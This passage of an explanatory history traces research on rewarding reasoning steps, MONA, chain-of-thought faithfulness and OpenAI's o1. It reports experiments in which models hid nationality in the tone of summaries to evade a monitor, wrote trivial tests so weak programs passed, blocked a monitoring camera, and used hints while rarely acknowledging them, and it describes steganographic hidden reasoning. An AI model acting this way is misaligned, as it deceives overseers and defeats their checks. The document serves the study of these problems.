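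The researchers also did not use step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. When OpenAI announced the work, it described a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The paper's description is more careful. In it, the researchers call training the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning a natural next step, which they leave aside. Choosing among finished solutions does not change how the model writes them. A model trained against a judge of its reasoning may learn to write steps to get high scores from the judge, so training it that way would be a different test of safety from the one OpenAI ran.

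Whether the tax is negative also depends on whether the cost of labeling is counted. MATH has an answer key, so outcome feedback was free and practically unlimited, whereas the step labels took a large paid workforce. Step feedback gave better results for the same solutions, but a developer with a fixed budget might do better with millions of automatically checked answers. Lightman and colleagues expect process supervision to compare more favorably in fields without answer keys, where people would have to read the solutions anyway. They had no evidence from such fields, and both the paper and the announcement say that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

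Developers who adopt step feedback because it raises scores will drop it when another method raises them more, as DeepSeek did after an unsuccessful trial of step rewards for its R1 model.

### Safety and capability motives in the two papers

The DeepMind paper reports a clear capability gain, with its best system cutting the previous record for final-answer error on GSM8K from 16.8 to 12.7 percent. But concern for safety determined what the team measured. A group interested only in scores would have had little reason to pay annotators to look for mistakes in solutions that had reached the correct answer. Uesato and colleagues also give a practical reason for checking the steps, since a student needs correct steps as much as a correct answer.

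The OpenAI paper shows more concern for safety in its discussion than in its design. The introduction begins with the falsehoods that models produce, which limit both reliability and ability because one bad step can ruin a long solution. It lists more precise feedback as the first advantage of process supervision, followed by the benefits for alignment. Cobbe, Kosaraju and John Schulman had all worked on the GSM8K verifiers, which gave high scores to some flawed solutions, and judging the steps was an obvious fix. Several of the authors later worked on o1.

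Others had the same idea without using Ought's vocabulary. *On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners* (2022) introduced a verifier that scored steps. According to Uesato and colleagues, the verifier's labels were generated automatically by matching the numbers in intermediate calculations. DeepMind tried that method and found it slightly worse than using human labels. Step-level scoring would therefore very likely have appeared without the safety argument, though perhaps not using 800,000 human judgements.

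### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

Rewarding each step does not remove the incentive to cheat if training also rewards a step for what happens later. Suppose an AI can take an honest first step or a subtly dishonest one. The overseer thinks both look good and gives each a reward of 0.9. The honest step leads to a final reward of 0.7 and the dishonest one to a final reward of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it strengthens the dishonest step, which totals 1.9, over the honest one, which totals 1.6.

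Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a remedy at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training at step t favours the action that maximises

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA instead favours the action that maximises

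rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement in advance and must not base it on what actually happens. In the example above, both first steps earn 0.9 and training has no reason to prefer the dishonest one. The AI can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer when it takes them.

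One of the training runs in Uesato's 2022 paper had already come close to this. At each step the model wrote 96 candidates, and the system kept the one with the highest step score. But the reward model that produced those scores had first been trained on outcomes, and there was little to gain from cheating on school mathematics.

Farquhar and colleagues built tasks that rewarded cheating. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assessed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time.

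With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had "very little disposable income". The monitor found almost nothing to penalise, and the decisions were more accurate than was possible without information about nationality. With the same rewards, the model trained with MONA reached roughly 70 percent accuracy, the most possible from cash flow alone, and changing the nationality made no difference.

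The penalty probably did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding results can produce hidden reasoning in text that looks acceptable, but it is weaker evidence that monitors cause models to hide their reasoning.

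In another task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and then for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. Results were similar over longer sequences of actions in a simple grid game where an agent could block the camera monitoring it.

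The ban on using results proved essential. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned. The ban also rules out a common way of labeling steps without people, which is to rate each step by how often attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. Developers also call this method process supervision, although its ratings are based on outcomes.

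Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has costs. It does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected answer to each test. An AI trained with it would also find it hard to discover anything like "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, since no overseer would have approved it in advance. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, because they expect developers to be able to detect most cheating for now. They developed it for AI whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

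When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discussed the method with readers in a blog post also called *MONA*, one reader asked why companies had not already adopted it if it worked so well. One of the three declined to speculate about companies, but said that the method would often lower the measured reward. So the alignment tax, which Lightman's team had found to be negative, is expected to be positive for MONA. The two results are compatible because good steps and good results mostly go together on mathematics problems with a reliable answer key, while MONA is meant for tasks where the best-scoring plan may be a bad one.

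The discussion also shows where the idea came from. Steven Byrnes asked whether MONA was the proposal he had criticised in 2023 in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. The same author replied that it was, and that he had learned of it from Christiano or his blog posts, and from Uesato. Byrnes knew the idea from Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had cited Ought's post but, according to Byrnes's 2023 piece, got the idea mainly from Christiano. The MONA paper cites a 2014 essay by Christiano and acknowledges conversations with Uesato about process supervision, but does not cite Ought.

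Safety advocates clearly influenced this research: one of the people who shaped Ought's argument led the DeepMind experiment, and OpenAI adopted his terms and some of his reasoning. The influence came from a small circle around Christiano and Uesato, and Ought's post was one public statement of its views. It affected how laboratories studied rewarding reasoning, but not whether their models wrote their reasoning out. Neither paper shows that step rewards were used to train a released model.

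## The argument that agents which think aloud are safer, and tests of whether their words can be trusted

While DeepMind and OpenAI studied how to reward written reasoning, other alignment researchers asked whether people could oversee an AI by reading its reasoning. Wei's team at Google had already shown that a few examples in a prompt could get a model to reason in text, so these researchers did not need to persuade anyone to build such models, only to show that the text was worth reading. The main arguments for reading it date from 2022 and 2023, and experiments on whether written reasoning is faithful followed within months.

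### Lanham's three conditions

On 3 August 2022 Tamera Lanham proposed a research direction she called externalized reasoning oversight. She was a machine-learning engineer who had moved into safety research and was then in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. She suggested forcing a language model to "think out loud" and checking its reasoning as well as its answer. A model that intends to deceive its developers may give harmless answers until it acts, so its answers reveal little about its intentions. If it has to work out the deception in text, an overseer can catch it earlier.

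Her conclusion was that people could detect and stop reasoning they disapprove of, such as plans to deceive them or gain power. It holds only if three conditions do:

1. Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, so that they can trust that no disapproved reasoning is going on unseen.
2. Developers can build models that pass these tests and still compete with ordinary ones.
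3. People or automated tools can oversee the reasoning and act on what they find.

Lanham used "authenticity" to mean roughly what researchers now call faithfulness. She had drafted some tests that relied on researchers' ability to edit a model's written reasoning as well as read it. She kept them in a separate document behind a simple puzzle to prevent web scrapers from adding them to a future model's training data.

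For the second condition, Lanham suggested giving a model fewer layers, so that it could do less reasoning internally and would depend more on its text. For the third, a monitor could block an action when the reasoning behind it looked bad. Developers could also train the model on human approval of its reasoning, but she warned that this might teach it to disguise its reasoning.

Comments on Lanham's proposal raised most of the difficulties that researchers have faced since. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out that most species humans have driven extinct died out as a side effect of something else, such as clearing a forest. A powerful AI might harm people in the same way without thinking about them, and its reasoning would then contain nothing for an overseer to find. Lanham accepted that her proposal, which addressed only reasoning that people would disapprove of if they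 saw it, left many other dangers untouched.

Another reader thought the first condition was as hard to meet as solving interpretability itself, since anyone who could confirm that the text matched the model's internal thinking would already understand that thinking. A third warned that training a model on whether its conclusions are correct would make its language drift away from ordinary human use, because the model would do better by packing more into each word. Developers now train reasoning models largely on whether their conclusions are correct.

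Someone from Ought commented that the proposal resembled Ought's own approach of supervising the reasoning process, except that Lanham left open whether developers would train that whole process for results.

### Roger's reasons to expect plans in plain sight

In late 2022 Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, argued that one kind of model would reason openly without any special effort. He had in mind a GPT-style model that developers train only to predict text and that performs about as well as a person when it writes out its reasoning. His argument runs roughly as follows:

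1. A model can carry out only a limited number of consecutive operations before it has to write a token. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Roger compared this with human intuition, where a thought that takes 200 milliseconds allows about 200 firings of a neuron in sequence.
2. Planning to deceive people takes many more consecutive steps, because the planner has to imagine how others would respond to various actions.
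3. A model that has learned only from human text reasons in ways that people can follow, since hardly any of that text contains hidden messages.
4. To start hiding its reasoning, the model would first have to work out why and how to do so. That also takes many steps, so it would have to do this planning in readable text.

Developers could therefore use such a model for alignment research and restart it whenever it wrote something alarming. Frequent alarming outputs would also be useful evidence for governments that nobody should build such systems yet.

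Roger labelled the post as speculation and listed ways it could be wrong. The second premise is probably the weakest, because nobody had measured how many steps deception takes, and a model might learn a shortcut from examples. The argument also excludes nearly every model people use, because developers turn text predictors into assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Roger expected to make the reasoning opaque. Rewards can train a model to compress its reasoning and to hide whatever an overseer would mark down.

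Gwern Branwen, who had documented the AI Dungeon players' discovery, described in a comment how a model could start hiding its reasoning by accident. Human raters like answers that are both short and correct, but hard problems take more working than a short answer has room for. Suppose a model assigns similar probabilities to two answers to a multiplication, but slightly favours the lower one after writing "a" and the higher one after "an". If it writes "a" and the lower answer is right, training strengthens both the choice of "a" and its link to the lower answer. After many such accidents, a bland opening sentence could encode the intermediate results of a calculation without any reader noticing. Later models might then learn the code from text on the internet.

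This is a form of steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary-looking text. Roger later studied it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They showed that developers could train language models to use encoded reasoning, but that having another model reword the text could remove most of the hidden information.

### Christiano's case for better agents

Paul Christiano made the most controversial of these arguments in mid-2023. He headed the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team was testing language-model agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. Some people who worried about AI risk thought that publishing such tests would speed up dangerous technology. The team asked Christiano to explain why he wanted it to share more.

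Part of his answer was that people handle risks better when they know what AI can do. He guessed that realistic improvements in this understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and that the benefits of sharing information were five to ten times the costs. This holds even if faster progress on agents is bad. But Christiano also argued that faster progress on agents might be harmless or even good:

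1. Concern about AI takeover comes mainly from training ever larger systems for results, by methods that leave their workings obscure.
2. An agent consists of parts that each do a task people understand and that pass their results along in a form people can read. It can choose steps that a person would rate highly, so nobody has to define a measurable final goal that it could learn to game.
3. With better agent design, developers can reach a given level of ability using weaker models. Christiano thought that a weaker model was less likely to be deceptive.

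He concluded that, at any given level of ability, AI is safer when more of that ability comes from agent design and less from larger models.

Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and, he supposed, far less on agents. He therefore expected cheap improvements to agents to accumulate, and thought developers might make them all at once later, when models were more dangerous. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also thought that an extra day for technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On these figures, the half day gained later would be worth as much as the day lost now. He thought an extra day later would be worth even more for policy work.

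The timing alone left him undecided, but he leaned towards yes because he thought readable agents were safer. He was still hesitant about anyone speeding up agents on purpose, and strongly discouraged people from choosing this as a way to improve safety.

### Habryka's reply and how the predictions fared

The first reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thought Christiano was describing a kind of agent that few people would build. He wrote that splitting tasks into readable pieces hardly ever improved performance, and that Auto-GPT, the best-known agent of the time, did not really work. He expected developers to train models end to end in complicated, game-like environments until they could plan over long periods. He thought this would be the fastest route to capable agents, but that it would produce nothing "particularly easy to audit or align", and he considered it among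 the worst ways AI could develop. He also predicted that chain of thought would become less faithful as models improved, and that they would come to do the same reasoning internally.

Christiano answered that models were already doing well by imitating human steps, and offered to bet that this would continue. He expected a growing gap between what models could do when answering immediately and what they could do with a chain of thought or tools. He gave a 50 percent chance that splitting a task into parts with separate contexts would help about as much as chain of thought. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

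That last guess was wrong, because reinforcement learning on results produced the reasoning models and greatly improved them, as Habryka had expected. But Christiano had also predicted that models trained this way would still use steps that look comprehensible to people, and most did. Reasoning models also widened the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning, as he had said. Habryka's prediction that internal reasoning would take over has not come true in general, although the best models can now do much harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

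Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, as a case where the surrounding program mattered. Its makers had removed parts of the program one at a time and found that the agent performed worse. Habryka agreed it was a good example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same result mostly through reinforcement learning.

Christiano also wrote in his post that people discovered chain of thought independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that staff at OpenAI, where he worked in those years, had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. If he remembers correctly, OpenAI did not need the AI Dungeon players to suggest the idea. It may have come from the company's own alignment researchers, since Christiano had described systems that use written reasoning and task decomposition in an essay as early as 2016. But he cited that essay to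 show that his views had held up, and did not claim that anyone had built chain of thought because of it. He doubted that such innovations depend much on any particular person.

### Goals written in English

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with a different argument. They use the term "language agent" for a system that keeps its beliefs, goals, plans and observations in files of ordinary language and uses a language model to decide what to do with them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are such agents. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for their votes. Anyone can find out why he is talking to his neighbours by reading his files.

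They argue that this design eases three problems:

- **Rewards that miss the point.** A developer who trains an agent with numerical rewards may reward the wrong thing. An AI that earned points for hitting targets in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same ones and never finished. A language agent's goal can simply state that it should win the race.
- **Goals that change with the setting.** An AI learned to collect shields in a world full of monsters, and kept collecting them in a world without any. A language agent can record that it wants the shields only for protection.
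- **Decisions nobody can explain.** People can explain a language agent's behaviour by its written beliefs and goals, much as they explain each other's.

To put a figure on the benefit, they start from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gives a 40 percent chance that safe advanced AI will be much harder to build than equally capable unsafe AI, and then a 65 percent chance that some systems will meet situations that lead them to seek power. He puts the chance that this permanently disempowers humanity at 40 percent, and the chance that the result counts as an existential catastrophe at 95 percent. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened and that someone has built general AI. Together they give

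0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower this estimate by about a factor of ten. They would reduce the first and third figures very substantially and the second moderately, giving, for example, 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.95, or about 0.01.

One reader objected that companies would probably train the language model itself to pursue goals, because such a system would be more useful or profitable. The philosophers replied that this would be a different architecture, and that its dangers do not count against theirs. The reply is a fair defence of the definition, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on what companies choose to build. Today's agents often combine both designs. They keep plans in readable files and use a model that developers have trained on results.

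The philosophers also considered whether the language model inside an agent could use the agent for its own purposes. The model retains no memory between calls, so it would have to form a plan to manipulate the agent and store it where the model could find it later but outside observers could not detect it. This is an obstacle only if people can trust the text in the files, which is Lanham's first condition.

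### The tests of 2023

The 2023 experiments are now of historical interest because they used models that developers had not trained to reason at length, but researchers still use their methods.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations leave out influences on their answers. In one version, the prompt included several solved multiple-choice questions with the options arranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the prompt suggested an answer. Across 13 sets of difficult questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models gave wrong answers that fit the bias and justified them with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

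Anthropic released two further studies in July. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences per chain.

In one test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably came after the decision. The researchers plotted how often the shortened reasoning led to the original answer and used the area above that curve as a score. A score of zero means the reasoning never affected the answer, and higher scores mean it mattered more.

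In another test, researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model used the altered number even though the question still gave 24. It calculated 6 percent and chose the wrong option, 4.67 percent.

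| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

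The model relied most on its reasoning for the algebra problems that Ling's team collected in 2017, where the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. For easy science questions, which the model could answer anyway, the reasoning usually had little effect on the answer. On the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, which shows that a model can rely on its reasoning even when the reasoning isn't very useful.

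The other two tests checked for hidden computation. Like Wei's team, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy again did not rise. They also had a model reword the reasoning, in case the exact phrasing carried a code (steganography), and they cite Gwern on the pressure that might produce one. Performance stayed about the same, which suggests that this model, at least, was not hiding information in its wording.

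Each of these tests rules out one way that reasoning can be unfaithful, but none can prove that it is faithful, and the team did not claim otherwise. A model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave something important out of it, as the models in Turpin's study did.

The team also found that larger models were less faithful than smaller ones on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this result. The team rated a model as less faithful the more often it gave the same answer with and without its reasoning, but a larger model may do so because it can answer correctly without the reasoning. If so, the score partly measures ability. The reasoning could still accurately explain why the answer is right, even though the model did not need to write it.

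The second Anthropic study, led by Ansh Radhakrishnan, compared ordinary chain of thought with splitting a question into subquestions. In the strictest version, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, a form of the factored cognition Ought had favoured. Splitting questions made the reasoning considerably more faithful by several measures, but kept only part of the accuracy that chain of thought provides.

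This is because, when a user suggests a wrong answer, a model that answers subquestions separately never sees the suggestion while it works on them. Some of the improvement is built into the method, though, because a model that must combine earlier answers has little choice but to depend on them. The more faithful method also reduced accuracy, whereas OpenAI had reported a negative alignment tax for process supervision two months earlier. Lanham summarized both studies on LessWrong in *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, writing that whether a model ignores its reasoning depends on the task and the model's size.

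### Reasoning models and hints

Reasoning models write much more than four sentences, so researchers had to repeat the tests. In 2025 an Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen adapted Turpin's method. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. The hints included a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a statement that the answer had been obtained improperly.

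Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. More training on results made the chains more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. In a further experiment, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward but mentioned this in less than 2 percent of cases, which is the most worrying of these results for anyone who wants to catch cheating by reading the chains.

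*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, making 41,832 runs in all. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did, which suggests that unfaithfulness is not an inevitable result of scale.

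Models also acknowledged some types of hint more than others, at 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 percent for hints from a user's opinion. By a keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of their final answers did. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it when they answer. The count is weak evidence of suppression, since an answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning, but it is a good reason for overseers to read the reasoning as well as the answer.

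These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little, but the gap between 40 and 90 percent is too large for differences in method to explain.

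Other experiments gave mixed results. Young reports that Feng and colleagues found reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though they tested only one kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. An overseer mainly needs to know about harmful influences, so a low average across both kinds of hint can make a model look harder to monitor than it is.

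Researchers have also begun to compare a model's written reasoning with its internal activations. A probe is a small program that makes predictions from those activations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would use a hint. These early predictions were as accurate as those of another language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate.

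In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated the activity in each layer of a model into words as the model wrote. They trained a classifier on these traces to detect where the written reasoning differs from the model's computation, and the classifier also worked on other datasets and architectures. This is close to the authenticity test that Lanham wanted. It also supports a reader's 2022 comment to her that such a test would require interpretability, because the researchers had to examine the model's internal activity to check its written reasoning.

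### What the advocates gave up and what they kept

Lanham became more cautious within months. In an interview after she joined Anthropic, she said she was more worried that ordinary progress would make her approach useless, for example if developers found a way for models to think longer without readable text. She still considered it worth a few people's time. Chain of thought was already the default technique, and she thought it was more likely to remain so than to be replaced by any particular alternative. Her 2023 paper made a narrower claim than her post. It concluded that reasoning can be faithful if developers choose the task and the model carefully.

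Roger had conceded from the start that his argument would not cover models trained with human feedback. He later helped write Anthropic's 2025 study and the paper by Korbak and colleagues that asks developers to keep reasoning monitorable.

The claim that has held up best is that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the task is too hard to do without it. A model does not need written steps to follow a hint or answer an easy science question, so it can leave them out of its explanation. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak gave two reasons to expect readable reasoning. The first is the limit in Roger's first premise, which is consistent with the 2023 results for algebra. The second is that current models tend to write out their plans and often fail to leave something out even when told to, though further training could change this.

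Some people still defend Christiano's view that written reasoning is safer than the alternative. In a discussion of *agi with rl is bad news for safety*, one reader argued that chain of thought gets more ability out of the same underlying model, so less of the work is hidden. Another compared this hope to symbolic reasoning, which AI researchers favoured for decades although it achieved almost nothing outside simple problems. The hint experiments do not settle this dispute, because they show that written reasoning leaves things out, but not that a model that wrote nothing would be easier to oversee.

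### From a forum post to Anthropic

Lanham's post is the clearest case so far of advocacy leading to laboratory research. She soon became a research resident at Anthropic, working on externalized reasoning oversight under that name, and less than a year after the post she led the study that altered models' reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cite the post for its discussion of reasoning produced after a decision. She had thanked one of the co-authors, Evan Hubinger, in the post. Anthropic may have hired her as much for her engineering experience as for the post, but it let her pursue the research programme she had described there.

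Anthropic's 2025 study continued the work of the first papers. Radhakrishnan and Roger helped write it, as did Uesato and Leike, who had worked on process supervision at DeepMind and OpenAI.

These advocates had a documented influence on how Anthropic tests written reasoning, through people it employed and experiments the advocates had proposed. They did not cause models to reason in text, since capability researchers had already made the technique popular before Lanham and Roger responded to it. Christiano had described something like it years earlier, but he says chain of thought would have appeared anyway.

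## OpenAI's o1: the people, the stated aims and the design

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first major reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch announcement, put o1 in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. Other companies soon built their own reasoning models, and newer models score much higher.

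If safety advocacy shaped any reasoning model, it was most likely o1. OpenAI published its process-supervision paper, which cited Ought, the year before o1, and several of the researchers who wrote it later built o1. OpenAI has also released a list of o1's contributors and an account of its safety testing, and its researchers have described the project in interviews.

### Who built it

OpenAI's credits for o1 name 21 "foundational contributors", then leaders, core contributors and others, with the safety staff in a separate part. Some of these people had written earlier papers on step-by-step reasoning:

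| Earlier paper | Its authors who worked on o1 |
|---|---|
| Process supervision (OpenAI, 2023) | Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever (foundational); Bowen Baker (contributor and safety tester) |
| Process and outcome feedback (DeepMind, 2022) | Francis Song (foundational); Jonathan Uesato (preparedness evaluations) |
| GSM8K and its verifiers (OpenAI, 2021) | Jerry Tworek (overall leader); Mark Chen and Lukasz Kaiser (leaders); Cobbe and Kosaraju (foundational); Christopher Hesse (supporting leader); Mo Bavarian (contributor) |
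| Scratchpads (Google, 2021) | David Dohan (core contributor) |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (Google, 2022) | Jason Wei (foundational) |

The overlap with OpenAI's process-supervision paper is larger than the table shows. Lightman and colleagues thank 15 people by name, and 11 of them also worked on o1. Four of those 11 were foundational contributors: Song, Jonathan Gordon, Giambattista Parascandolo and Daniel Selsam. In all, eight of the 21 foundational contributors had co-written the paper or helped with it.

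The people most closely associated with the safety argument had smaller roles in o1 or none. Uesato worked on preparedness evaluations, which are OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Jan Leike, who had led the alignment team, and John Schulman do not appear in the credits (the Reimar Leike listed there is someone else). Both had moved to Anthropic before the release, but that does not fully explain their absence, because OpenAI named Sutskever as a foundational contributor even though he had also left, to start his own company.

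o1's connection with GSM8K, the 2021 paper on school word problems, is at least as strong as its connection with the process supervision paper. Seven of the GSM8K paper's twelve authors worked on o1, including one who led the whole project, compared with five of the process supervision paper's ten. The GSM8K paper's introduction doesn't mention any dangers from advanced AI.

The credits therefore show that some of the people who built o1 knew the safety argument for supervising reasoning, since several had put their names to it, but not that anyone acted on it. They had also spent years trying to make models better at mathematics, and a company will naturally give a new reasoning project to its reasoning specialists, so the list might look much the same if Ought had never written its post.

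### What the builders said they wanted

Soon after the launch, three foundational contributors to o1 explained how it came about in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Noam Brown had earlier researched poker-playing AI, and he often compared o1 with DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the best human players if it had to move immediately. But its method of searching possible moves did not work for poker. Brown wanted a method that would let a language model benefit from extra thinking time on any subject. He thought the extra time helped most with problems like Sudoku, where a solution is much easier to check than to find.

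Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to get models to solve mathematics problems, and he and his colleagues had built several "bespoke systems" to do it. He doubted the new approach until a model trained with it scored higher on mathematics tests than any of those systems. In its chain of thought, the researchers saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and go back to look for another way, which they called backtracking. Lightman had long hoped to see this, but had not expected it from a model that only predicts the next token. Brown said the team had often discussed how to produce such behaviour, and that it emerged almost by itself once they let the model think for longer.

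In this account, reading the chain of thought mattered because it showed the researchers that their method was working. Lightman also said "one of the cool things" about o1 is that people can read the chains and see how the model is thinking, but he did not say the team had set out to make the chains readable. When the three explained where their ideas and confidence came from, they talked about games, mathematics and the earlier GPT models, and named no alignment research.

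Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gave a longer history in a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said OpenAI was beginning to experiment in 2020 with test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than to train. It started developing reasoning in earnest in 2021, after the staff who founded Anthropic had left. McGrew called reasoning a "missing piece" and compared GPT-3 to a person trying to multiply two five-digit numbers without a scratch pad.

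Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on this problem. He showed some of his first slides in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a recorded talk with the same title as the launch announcement. In one test, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. GPT-3 gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, but 46 is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and got the correct total, 322. Instructions like "think step by step" raised its scores a lot across many such problems.

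By this account, someone at OpenAI was using the instruction before Ought published its case for supervising process in April 2022, and before Kojima's team made the instruction famous that May. AI Dungeon players had posted similar tricks in July 2020, so Parascandolo could have heard of the idea from them, but it is also easy to think of.

He and McGrew gave the same reason for moving from prompts to reinforcement learning: people publish their conclusions but seldom write down the thinking behind them, so a model cannot learn much about thinking from the internet. MIRI had noticed the same gap in 2021 and offered to pay writers to fill it. OpenAI instead had the model develop its own way of reasoning.

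OpenAI continued to use mathematics as its testing ground after o1. In 2025 Alexander Wei, a core contributor to o1, told Scientific American that he belonged to an OpenAI team called MathGen, and that the team had decided to attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad because of its recent progress. The process-supervision paper also seems to have been part of this long effort. Lightman led the paper during the years he says he spent mostly on mathematics. Before training any reward models, he and his colleagues trained their language models on MathMix, a dataset of about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical problems, solutions and discussion that Parascandolo and Selsam helped assemble.

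These accounts are all recollections, and guests on a technology podcast have reason to focus on what their product can do. But Brown, Lightman, McGrew and Parascandolo all explained the project's origins without mentioning a safety motive, even though one would have made OpenAI look good.

### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI has published only an outline of o1's training. According to the launch announcement, the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to use its chain of thought better. Performance improved with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer.

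In the recorded talk, Ahmed El-Kishky, another foundational contributor, compared the trained model with an ordinary model asked to think step by step. He said the trained model's chains of thought are longer and better, and that it corrects its own errors, drops strategies that seem unlikely to work and splits hard problems into smaller ones.

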